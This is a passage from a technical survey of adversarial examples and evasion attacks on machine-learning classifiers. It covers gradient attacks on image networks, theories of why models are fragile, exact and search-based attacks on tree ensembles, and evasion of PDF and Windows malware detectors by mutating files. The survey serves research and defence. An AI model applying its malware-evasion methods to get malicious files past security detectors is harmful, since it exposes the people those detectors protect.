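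"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports finding an adversarial example for every image tried, on every network. For AlexNet, a leading photo-recognition network, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. In the paper's printed examples, AlexNet labels every altered image an ostrich. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on none of the same images.

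Random noise harms a network far less than changes chosen to fool it. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, which made them barely readable to a person, and a network still classified 51 per cent correctly. Changes chosen to fool a small network, with a standard deviation of only 0.063, reduced its accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie in small pockets that random sampling almost never hits.

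### Projected gradient descent and Carlini and Wagner's attack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) on images is even closer to the attack of 2013. Madry and colleagues used it both to attack networks and to train them in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Each step replaces x by

Π[x + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))],

where y is the correct label. Every pixel moves by α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then moves back any pixel that differs from the original by more than ε or has left the valid range. With ε at 8 levels and α at 2, a pixel can reach its limit in four steps, and the attack recomputes the gradient before each one. (The fast gradient sign method is a single step of size ε.) Kurakin and colleagues had published an iterative attack of this kind in 2016. Biggio credits Madry's version with adding random noise to the starting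 point.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to looking for the smallest change, with a better objective. A network that chooses among several classes computes a raw score for each, called a logit, and a final operation turns the logits into probabilities. Their attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ),

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i and t is the wrong class that the attacker wants. The second term stops falling once class t leads all the others by κ. To keep pixels valid, Carlini and Wagner write x′ as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 whatever w is, and search over w. For each image they try 20 values of c, chosen by binary search, and run 10,000 steps for each with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step size.

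In a test on digits with randomly chosen target classes, attacks that measured the gap in probabilities succeeded 44 per cent of the time, while those that measured it in logits always succeeded. Near an unaltered image, the network's confidence is so high that the probabilities hardly respond to small changes. The same kind of flat region had stalled descent on the PDF networks. Biggio and colleagues escaped it with the density term, while Carlini and Wagner avoided it by using the logits, which are the scores before the softmax.

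Their new attack targeted defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. The defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent, but the new attack succeeded on every image. The 0.5 per cent, like the 0.025 per cent for PDF files, had therefore reflected the weakness of the attacks used.

| Attack | Objective | Constraint | Solver |
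|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | Lowest score, with a pull towards legitimate samples | Total change at most d_max; valid features | Gradient descent with projection |
| Szegedy and colleagues | Small change plus loss for the wrong label | Valid pixels | L-BFGS, with a search over c |
| PGD | Highest loss for the correct label | No pixel changes by more than ε; valid pixels | Signed gradient steps with projection |
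| Carlini and Wagner | Small change plus gap in logits | Valid pixels, through tanh | Adam, with a search over c |

### The smallest change or the most confident error

The Szegedy and Carlini-Wagner attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error. The size of that change is the distance from the input to the model's decision boundary, so it measures how sensitive the model is around that input. The 2013 attack and PGD limit the size of the change and look for the most confident error within that limit, which measures how much damage an attacker can do under it.

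Spammers and malware authors have reason to go well past the boundary. In the earlier example, the spam message with three good words passed with a score of −0.1, but the filter's owner could block it by lowering the threshold to −0.2. A message with a score of −3 would still get through, and it would be more likely to pass a filter whose weights differed slightly from the attacker's estimates.

Biggio and Roli therefore consider it a misconception that adversarial examples should change the input as little as possible. To test security, they recommend finding the most confident errors at a range of budgets, which gives a full security evaluation curve. They argue that an average smallest change offers no guarantee about the worst case. That is a fair objection to reporting only an average, but an attack that found the true smallest change for every input would also give the whole curve,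 because the error rate at budget ε is the share of inputs whose smallest change is no larger than ε. The choice between smallest changes and most confident errors matters more when the attacker has to guess at the model or the owner can adjust it. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops at the decision boundary when its parameter κ is 0 and goes past it when κ is larger. With a larger κ, they made high-confidence examples on an ordinary network that also fooled a distilled one.

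### Who discovered adversarial examples?

Biggio and colleagues presented their attack at a conference in 2013, and Szegedy and colleagues posted the first version of their paper online on 21 December that year. Biggio and Roli accept that Szegedy and colleagues made their discovery independently, but argue that later work on deep networks kept rediscovering known results. Their examples are the gradient attack, projected iterative steps, surrogate models and high-confidence errors, all of which are in the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues. Biggio and colleagues in turn credit a precursor, Golland's 2002 technique for finding the direction in which a kernel classifier best separates two classes.

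Biggio and Roli describe the altered digits as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear models, but according to the 2013 paper, the SVM in that experiment was linear. The paper's evidence on nonlinear models comes from the PDF files.

The method was in print before Szegedy and colleagues' paper, but they discovered that imperceptible changes to an image are enough to fool a deep network. Researchers on deep networks usually credit them with this, and the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) calls them the first to do it. Nothing in the 2013 experiments pointed to this result. The altered 3 had visibly changed, and visibility did not matter for the PDF files because nobody looks at their keyword counts. Szegedy and colleagues worked with photographs and fooled one of the best image classifiers of the time with changes of less than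 1 per cent per pixel. Biggio and Roli themselves call the size of the changes surprising. Szegedy and colleagues also showed that the same altered image could fool networks trained separately on different data, whereas the 2013 surrogate had learned from the target's own labels.

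## Are linear models and deep networks vulnerable for the same reasons?

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are so nonlinear. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, argued that the networks are instead too linear. On this view, small changes to an input fool a deep network for the same reason that such changes fool a linear classifier with many inputs.

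### Many small changes

Suppose an attacker may change every feature of a linear classifier's input by at most ε. A change η moves the score by Σ wᵢηᵢ. Each term is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as wᵢ and is as big as the budget allows, so the best choice is ηᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ). The score then moves by

ε Σ |wᵢ| = εmn,

where n is the number of features and m is the mean absolute weight. A digit of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 features. If m is 0.05 and ε is 0.1, the score moves by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92, although the average pixel contributes only 0.005. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, the typical shift is 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14, which is 28 times smaller.

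The three good words in the toy spam filter lowered the score by 3.3, nearly as much, but they changed only three features, each of them completely. The dense attack depends on the sum of the absolute weights, while the good-word attack depends on a few individual weights being large. Suppose a second digit classifier has a weight of 3.92 on ten pixels and zero on all the others. Its absolute weights also sum to 39.2, so the dense attack moves its score by 3.92 as well. But turning just one of those ten pixels from black to white has the same effect, while in a classifier whose weights are all 0.05, one pixel moves the score by only 0.05.

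A network has no fixed weights on its inputs. For a small change, though, its loss J is approximately J(x) + Σ ηᵢ ∂J/∂xᵢ, which is linear in η, with the partial derivatives in place of the weights. The same reasoning then gives

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient computation. For logistic regression, it finds the worst possible change within the budget. With ε at 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, it raised the model's error rate on 3s and 7s from 1.6 to 99 per cent. For a network, the method is only as good as the approximation, but at the same ε Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, on 89.4 per cent of digits. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6 per cent.

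Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence for their explanation. They also pointed out that designers choose nearly linear units because these are easier to train. When they moved a digit further in the attack direction, the network's logits changed almost linearly, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range. This is hard to reconcile with the small pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had proposed.

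### Does the linear argument hold up?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that a shift of 3.92 cannot be judged without knowing how large the scores are. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, adding pixels increases the original score and the attacker's shift at the same rate, so their ratio stays the same. They enlarged the 3s and 7s to 200 × 200 pixels, giving each image over 50 times as many pixels, and trained a linear SVM at each size. At both sizes, the attacker had to change pixels by about 0.16 on average to fool the SVM on 99 per cent of the test digits.

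They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A trained linear SVM gives no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel in the right half. The smallest change that brings an image to the decision boundary therefore turns the right half grey, which a person would also see as halfway between the classes. This shows that a classifier can be linear and have many inputs without being fragile.

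What matters for a linear classifier is how far apart the classes are on average, as Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved. For two equally common classes and a score with no constant term,

ρ ≤ ½‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ + 2MR.

Here ρ is the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, μ₁ and μ₂ are the average inputs of the two classes, M is the length of the longest input, and R is the error rate. If the class averages are close together, every accurate linear classifier is fragile, however it is trained. Fawzi and colleagues also showed that a linear classifier tolerates random noise larger than the smallest successful attack by a factor that grows as √n, in line with the factor of 28 above.

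Their example has images of a single vertical or horizontal line, with a faint brightness a added to every pixel in the vertical class and subtracted in the horizontal one. A linear classifier can add up the pixels and get every image right, but an attacker only has to alter the brightness, and the distance to the boundary is a√n. A quadratic classifier can use products of pixels. For a 2 × 2 image, numbered down the columns, the score

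(x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃)

is 1 for vertical lines and −1 for horizontal ones, whatever a is. Its distance to the boundary is about 0.71. The bound for quadratic classifiers depends on how the products of pixels differ between classes instead of on the class averages. With equally common classes and no errors it is √(2K‖C₁ − C₂‖), where each C holds a class's average pixel products, the norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and K limits how lopsided the classifier may be between the two classes.

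Fawzi and colleagues concluded from this that classifiers are fragile when they are not flexible enough for the task. Their tests on digits supported this. The average change needed to switch the classification from 4 to 5 or the reverse was 0.08 for a linear SVM, 0.24 for a cubic one and 0.32 for one with a narrow RBF kernel, though the last figure may partly reflect how easily descent gets stuck on narrow kernels. Flexibility hardly helped on photographs of planes and cars, where the figures were 0.04, 0.04 and 0.06, while the nearest photograph of the other class was 0.39 away on average. Large networks are more flexible than any of these models and are still fragile, so a lack of flexibility cannot fully explain fragility.

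Networks are also less linear than the argument assumes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks that are exactly linear within each of many small regions. It found that an image and its fast-gradient adversarial example lie in different regions, and that the line between them crosses more regions than a line in a random direction. It concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear account. But the number of regions crossed does not measure how much the slope changes between them. The line may cross many regions while the network stays close enough to linear for a single step to work. Near-linearity would then explain why the attack needs so little computation, but not why training produces a model that such a small step can fool.

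### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is based on the fact that real images vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Suppose one class has x₁ = 1, the other has x₁ = −1, and x₂ stays within 0.001 of zero in both. The score x₁ separates the classes, and an attacker has to move an input by 1 to reach the boundary. The score x₁ + 100x₂ classifies every real input the same way, because the second term never exceeds 0.1 in size, but an attacker can reach its boundary by changing x₂ by about 0.01. This boundary is tilted almost parallel to the direction in which the data varies most, and no test on ordinary data would detect the tilt.

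A training algorithm might tilt the boundary in this way because it overfits. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5 per cent of their black-and-white images with pure noise, which no rule can classify reliably. An SVM with a normal penalty on complexity learned weights about 3 degrees from the line joining the class averages. Without the penalty, it fitted the noise perfectly and the angle was 87 degrees. The changes that then fooled it were barely visible and looked like noise, like those that fool deep networks. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty increased the angle from about 4 to 83 degrees.

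Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks are fragile for the same reason, but did not test this. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

### Predictive but fragile features

The tilt need not come from overfitting, however. Suppose x₁ averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while x₂ averages 0.02 and −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If both are normally distributed and vary independently, the most accurate classifier uses the score x₁ + 200x₂ and errs about 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for x₁ alone. An attacker can move an average member of the first class to the boundary by changing x₂ by only 0.025. The fragile feature is still informative, and using it is the right choice if accuracy is the only goal.

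Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that this happens in deep networks. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

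To find out whether such features help on new data, they ran the following experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, choose a class t and change the image slightly until the network classifies it as t.
3. Label the altered image t, so that a person would say the label is wrong.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

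When the label t was chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after ordinary training and 10 per cent by chance. In a harder version, t depended on the original class, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that learned what the animals look like would then call real dogs cats. The new network still got 43.7 per cent right, so it must have learned something from the tiny changes that also holds for ordinary photographs. Blind spots or overfitting in the first network would not produce this accuracy.

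Ilyas and colleagues also built images that kept only the features an adversarially trained network uses. A network trained on those images in the ordinary way had some resistance to attack.

The journal *Distill* published several replies. Gabriel Goh found that, with random labels, a small part of the accuracy could come from the changes adding a little of the target class's visible features. This cannot explain the harder version, where the visible features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of the weakness. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of trained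 weights, and argues that the theory of non-robust features does not cover them.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful these features are. It argues that if they were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues had measured only accuracy on the original classes.

### Is a good word a non-robust feature?

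The word "thesis" in the toy spam filter fits the definition. It is more common in the owner's legitimate mail than in spam, and this will probably be true of next week's mail too. But if spammers add it to everything they send, all spam will contain it and only some legitimate mail will, so the word will be evidence of spam instead of legitimate mail.

Anyone can see why "thesis" suggests legitimate mail, whereas the changes to the CIFAR-10 images look meaningless, but this difference may be smaller than it seems. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, adding a faint trace of whiskers to a picture of a dog would be much like adding a good word to spam.

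The vulnerability of both linear models and deep networks depends on what an attacker can change without defeating the attack's purpose. A spammer can pad a message with innocent words and keep the sales pitch intact, and an attacker can make small changes to an image's pixels without people noticing. One difference is that a spam filter's designer can read the list of words the filter uses and judge which ones are easy to fake.

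### Superposition

A newer explanation concerns how networks store features. Many researchers who study the inside of networks think of a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with n units can have at most n directions at right angles to each other. But if most features are absent from most inputs, a network can store many more than n features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is known as superposition. Because of this overlap, each active feature also produces a weak signal for others.

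Suppose 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. If an ordinary image activates two of them at a strength of 0.2, the target receives a false signal of 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is weak enough for the network to learn to ignore. An attacker who activates all 50 at the same strength produces a false signal of 1.0. As in the linear argument, many small contributions add up, but here they come from stored features instead of pixels.

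Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data caused the networks to pack in more of them and become easier to attack, apart from one dip in vulnerability where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the packing, but it made the networks more robust than that reduction would predict, so robustness depends on more than the amount of superposition.

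Gorton and Lewis could run only the second test on a real network, ResNet18 trained on photographs, because nobody knows how to control superposition directly in such a network. They could not measure superposition directly either, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features at a time, and took a smaller rebuilding error as a sign of less superposition. The error was smaller for adversarially trained networks. Gorton and Lewis could think of no cause other than reduced superposition, but the result also fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues. If adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, it has fewer features left to store.

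*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also attributes attacks to this overlap. It leaves open whether networks only suppress the interference or make some use of it.

### Fixed and learned features

The last layer of a deep network is usually a linear classifier, so the arithmetic of the good word attack and the dense attack applies to it too. But its inputs are features learned by the earlier layers, and an attacker can change them only by changing the pixels. If a tiny change in the pixels changes those features a lot, the network is fragile even when the last layer's weights are reasonable.

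Tanay and Griffin produced this effect in a linear model just by rescaling its inputs. They gave every direction in the digit data the same variance, a common preprocessing step, and then trained an SVM with the usual penalty on large weights. It misclassified only 1.5 per cent of test digits. The penalty kept the weights small on the rescaled features, but the rescaling had hugely magnified some directions in which the pixels barely varied. An attacker could therefore change the SVM's answer by moving the image a distance of about 10⁻¹⁸. In a deep network, training itself determines which directions the network magnifies.

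Learned features also mean that networks can, in principle, avoid being vulnerable to small changes. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear score cannot stay constant around each training point and still differ between points, so a small change in the right direction always alters it. A network with a large enough hidden layer can represent a function that is flat around every training point, but ordinary training does not encourage it to learn one.

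## How are decision trees and forests evaded when there is no gradient?

A decision tree compares single features with fixed thresholds. These thresholds divide the feature space into boxes, and the tree's output is constant within each box. A forest's output is also constant within boxes, but the boxes are smaller and more numerous. The gradient is zero inside each box and undefined at the edges where the output jumps, so an attacker who tried to follow it would never move from the starting point.

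Trees can be evaded without a gradient, but testing them with the wrong attack can make them look safe. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested XGBoost, a widely used program for building ensembles of trees, on phishing data. Its robustness score was 0.977 against ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient from small changes to the input, but 0.372 against Square Attack, a random search guided by the model's output score.

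The attacker needs to find the nearest box with the right label. Suppose a spam filter consists of three trees with one split each. The first votes "spam" if x₁ exceeds 0.5, the second if x₂ exceeds 0.3, and the third if x₁ exceeds 0.8. Two votes are enough to block a message. The thresholds make six boxes, with these numbers of votes:

| | x₁ ≤ 0.5 | 0.5 < x₁ ≤ 0.8 | x₁ > 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
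| x₂ > 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| x₂ ≤ 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A message at (0.9, 0.5) gets all three votes. Lowering x₁ to 0.5 removes two of them with a change of 0.4, but moving to (0.8, 0.3) also removes two, with a total change of only 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The attacker only has to consider the point in each box closest to the original message, so the search is finite. It can still take far too long by brute force, since a single threshold on each of a digit image's 784 pixels gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

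### The exact attack

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, wrote this search as a mixed-integer linear program, in which the objective and constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Standard solvers can rule out large groups of combinations without trying each one.

For the toy filter, let a be 1 if x₁ is at most 0.8, b be 1 if x₁ is at most 0.5, and c be 1 if x₂ is at most 0.3. Otherwise they are 0. Each variable that equals 1 removes one vote, so the attacker

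minimises 0.1a + 0.3b + 0.2c, subject to a + b + c ≥ 2 and b ≤ a.

Lowering x₁ from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 0.1 to the objective, and lowering it further to 0.5 adds another 0.3. The constraint b ≤ a is there because any number that is at most 0.5 is also at most 0.8. The solution is a = c = 1 and b = 0, with an objective value of 0.3.

Deeper trees also need a variable l for each leaf, equal to 1 if the input ends up there. The leaf variables of each tree must add up to 1. For a test with variable p, the program requires

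Σ l (leaves on the "true" side) ≤ p ≤ 1 − Σ l (leaves on the "false" side),

so choosing a leaf fixes the result of every test on the way to it. The ensemble's score is Σ vᵢlᵢ, where vᵢ is the value stored in leaf i, and a last constraint requires this score to cross the threshold. By changing the costs, the attacker can minimise the number of altered features, the total change or the Euclidean distance. The largest change to any one feature takes one extra variable. The program can also include rules about valid inputs, for example that exactly one of a group of features equals 1.

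The program grows in proportion to the model, but the time to solve it may grow much faster. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether any input gets a given label is NP-complete. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. They turn each clause into a small tree that outputs 1 if the values satisfy the clause, and otherwise minus the total number of clauses. The sum of the trees' outputs is then positive only if the values satisfy every clause.

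The same paper also gives an approximate attack for cases where the solver is too slow, designed to change as few features as possible. At each step it makes the one-feature change that moves the score furthest, and it stops when the label changes. On the toy filter it would lower x₁ to 0.5, which removes two votes at once. Ensembles often have thousands of trees, so rerunning the whole model for every possible change would take too long. Instead, the attack goes through each tree once and records which leaves the input could reach if one feature were different. It abandons a branch as soon as reaching it would require changing two features. This is faster by a factor of roughly the number of trees.

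### Are trees more fragile than other models?

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. Two were tree ensembles, a random forest of 80 trees and a set of 1,000 boosted trees. (Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to reduce the combined error of the trees already added.) The others were two logistic regressions, an SVM with an RBF kernel, a neural network with three hidden layers, and a shallow maxout network with two units of 30 weighted sums each. The logistic regressions misclassified 1.5 per cent of test images and the other models at most 0.25 per cent.

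Kantchelian and colleagues then looked for the smallest change that would fool each model on 100 images. The trees were the easiest to fool by all four measures of the change's size. The RBF machine seemed the hardest, but they attacked it and the deeper neural network with gradient descent or a step-by-step search, both of which can miss the smallest change and so make a model look harder to fool than it is. Their attacks on the logistic regressions and the maxout network were exact, and those models still took larger changes to fool than the trees did.

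They also saw this as evidence against the idea that excessive linearity makes models fragile, since boosted trees are extremely nonlinear. It does show that a model can be fragile without being close to linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues' argument was about neural networks, where linearity could still be a cause.

### Searching over real files

The exact attack returns a list of feature values, but a working file with those values may not exist. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, instead searched over actual PDF files using genetic programming, which makes random variants, keeps the best and varies those again. They attacked a copy of PDFrate, which is a random forest, and Hidost, which is Šrndić and Laskov's SVM with an RBF kernel. The attacker knew only the detectors' scores and roughly what kind of features they used.

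For each malicious file, the search kept a population of 48 variants for up to 20 generations. Each mutation deleted, inserted or replaced an object, taking any new objects from three harmless PDFs. The program then opened each variant in a virtual machine with an old version of Acrobat Reader, and recorded the web addresses it requested and the servers it looked up. If these no longer matched the original's, the program gave the variant the lowest possible rating and replaced it with a working file. It rated the remaining variants by the detector's score. It also saved sequences of mutations that had worked, and tried them on the next file.

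The search evaded both detectors with all 500 malicious files. For PDFrate, this took about a week on one desktop computer. Inserting a single page from a harmless file was enough for 155 of the files, much like adding good words to spam. In one example, a few added pages lowered PDFrate's score from 0.998 to 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5. But 100 of the files needed sequences of 48 to 354 mutations.

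Hidost had looked very secure in its designers' own test, but the attack in that test could only add content because the designers assumed that removing anything would break the file. Xu and colleagues could check whether the file still worked, so they let their search delete objects too.

Many detectors return only a verdict, which gives an attacker less information than a score. In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) attacked such a detector, a set of boosted trees that flagged about 1 per cent of harmless Windows programs. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Here the agent could make up to ten changes to a file, such as renaming a section, appending bytes or compressing the program, and received a reward only if the file evaded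 the detector. Anderson and colleagues trained the agent for 50,000 changes for each type of malware, then tested it on 200 new files of each type.

| Malware evading the detector | Trained agent | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| General collection | 24% | 23% |
| Adware | 19% | 18% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut, a virus | 10% | 9% |

The agent did barely better than making changes at random, so most of its success came from the changes available to it rather than from what it had learned. Compressing the program was the most common successful change for three of the four types. Its success rates were much lower than those against the PDF detectors, but it also had less information and far fewer attempts per file.

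Anderson and colleagues chose changes that should leave a program's behaviour intact, but ran only ten of the evasive files to check. Two did not run properly. One likely reason is that some malware deliberately breaks the rules of the file format, so a tool that rewrites the file by those rules can damage it. The share of files that evade the detector and still work is therefore probably lower than the table suggests.

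### Training trees to resist attack

Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, also works for trees if a search replaces the gradient. In each round of boosting, Kantchelian and colleagues used the fast attack to alter up to 28 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images, then fitted the next tree to the original and altered images together. Over 1,000 rounds, this produced more than 11 million altered images. The resulting model made slightly fewer errors on ordinary images than the original boosted trees, and an attacker had to alter more pixels to evade it than to evade any other model in the comparison.

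However, it was easier to fool than the original trees when the size of the change was measured in the other three ways. Training had prepared it only for attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. Its advantage in the number of pixels an attack must change is also less certain than it looks. The exact solver had not finished after a day, and the reported figures are the best solutions found within an hour, so smaller successful changes may exist.

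Anderson and colleagues retrained their malware detector on 1,543 evasive ransomware files, which reduced the agent's success on new ransomware from 12 to 8 per cent, a difference of at most eight files. The editing tool left traces, such as unusual section names, so the retrained detector may just have learned to recognise the tool. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* reports a larger gain from adding Square Attack examples to the training data. XGBoost's score on the phishing data rose from 0.372 to 0.755, about the same as a random forest's, but the gain on a network intrusion dataset was only 0.075.

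Training can also account for the attacker when choosing each split, as in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019). Suppose three legitimate messages have feature values of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.38, and four spam messages have values of 0.42, 0.45, 0.48 and 0.90. Ordinary training would put the threshold at about 0.40, which makes no errors. But if a spammer can lower the value by up to 0.1, three of the spam messages will get through. A threshold of 0.30 blocks one legitimate message but catches all the spam even under attack, so training that minimizes errors under attack would choose it.

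The worst case for an ensemble depends on all its trees together. It is easy to calculate if every tree has only one split and each feature has its own limit, because the attacker can choose the worst value of each feature separately and the effects add up. For deeper trees, a learner can use a cautious estimate that assumes the attacker reaches the worst leaf of every tree at once. This may be too pessimistic, since one tree's worst leaf could need a low value of x₁ and another's a high one. But if the input keeps its label even under this assumption, no attack within the limit can change it.

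### Trees and neural networks on tabular data

Trees are especially popular for tabular data, where each column is a named attribute, such as a loan applicant's income. Attacks designed for images often produce impossible rows in this kind of data. For example, a category usually takes up several columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest, so a small change to each column can leave an applicant partly in one category and partly in another. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that many evaluations count such rows as successful attacks.

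In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) required every altered row to obey the rules of its dataset. They compared a random forest and XGBoost with five neural networks trained for each task, and with TabPFNv2 and TabICL. These last two are networks that read labelled examples along with the new row and need no training on the task. The datasets covered loans, phishing addresses and intensive-care patients. Each cell below gives the percentage of positive cases that a model recognised before and after the attack.

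| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Most robust trained network (STG) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| Least robust trained network | 68.1 → 0.0 | 93.6 → 8.3 | 79.7 → 5.5 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |

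On all three datasets, both tree models ranked between the most and least robust networks. The tree models' robustness may be overstated, because the attack on them used only a genetic search, while the attack on the networks also used gradient steps. On the loan data, examples built to fool one of the networks reduced the forest's accuracy to 6.5 per cent, compared with 27.5 per cent when the forest was attacked directly.

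Trees did much better in a network intrusion test in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026). The attacker could alter 42 of the 82 features of a connection, including some that partly depend on the victim's replies, such as bytes per second, but not those that describe the replies alone. At the largest budget, enough to multiply a typical feature by about five, a black-box search reduced detection to 18.7 per cent for a convolutional network and 66.7 per cent for a transformer. Zaro then ran Kantchelian and colleagues' exact attack on the trees. It proved that the random forest would still detect at least 98.8 per cent of the tested intrusions, and XGBoost at least 99.3 per cent, whatever allowed changes the attacker made.

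The search was exact, so this cannot be another case of a weak attack. Zaro suggests, but did not test, that the trees rely largely on features the attacker was not allowed to change. If so, the result is due more to the features than to the trees. Models that were robust to altered versions of known attacks also did not necessarily recognise new ones. When Zaro left a whole family of attacks out of the training data, the random forest detected 76.2 per cent of that family on average, XGBoost only 40.2 per cent, and both neural networks less than 26 per cent.

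Results for kernel machines are also mixed. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) found them more robust than a fully connected neural network on two tabular datasets and less robust on a third. A model's type is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist evasion on a new tabular dataset.

### Exact checks for neural networks

Kantchelian and colleagues could attack their maxout network exactly because a unit that outputs the largest of several weighted sums is linear in pieces. The same holds for the ReLU, the standard unit in many deep networks, which computes a weighted sum z and outputs max(0, z). Suppose z must lie between L and U for any input within the attack budget, with L below zero and U above it. The unit's output y then satisfies

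y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ Ua, y ≤ z − L(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

Setting a to 1 forces y = z, and setting it to 0 forces y = 0. An integer program can combine these constraints across all the layers and search for an input that gets the wrong label. If the solver proves that none exists, the proof certifies that prediction.

Every unit that could be either on or off needs its own yes-or-no variable, so 50 such units allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion. Solvers can skip many of these combinations, but this gets harder when the bounds L and U are far apart, and they tend to widen from layer to layer. In a tree, each yes-or-no variable concerns a single input feature, and Kantchelian and colleagues' program needs no such bounds.

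Trees also allow faster methods. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) describes one that looks for groups of leaves, one from each tree, whose boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, all the boxes share a region, so the method only has to compare boxes in pairs. Another method combines integer programming with logical solvers and handles ensembles of 800 trees.

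## How does an attacker succeed without access to the model?

An attacker who cannot see a model's parameters can still send it inputs and learn from its outputs, or train a substitute model and attack that instead. First-N and Best-N send test messages to a spam filter to find "good words" that help spam get past it, but neither method guarantees how close the result is to the smallest change that would work.

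### Finding a nearly cheapest evasion

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, defined a problem that does include such a guarantee. The attacker starts with one blocked input and one that passes, and can submit any other feature values and see the verdict. Some input x⁰ is the message the attacker would most like to send, and departing from it costs

a(x) = Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢ⁰|,

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. The goal is to find an input that passes and costs at most k times as much as the cheapest one that does. The number of queries must be polynomial, which means that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features. The attacker doesn't have to learn the whole model.

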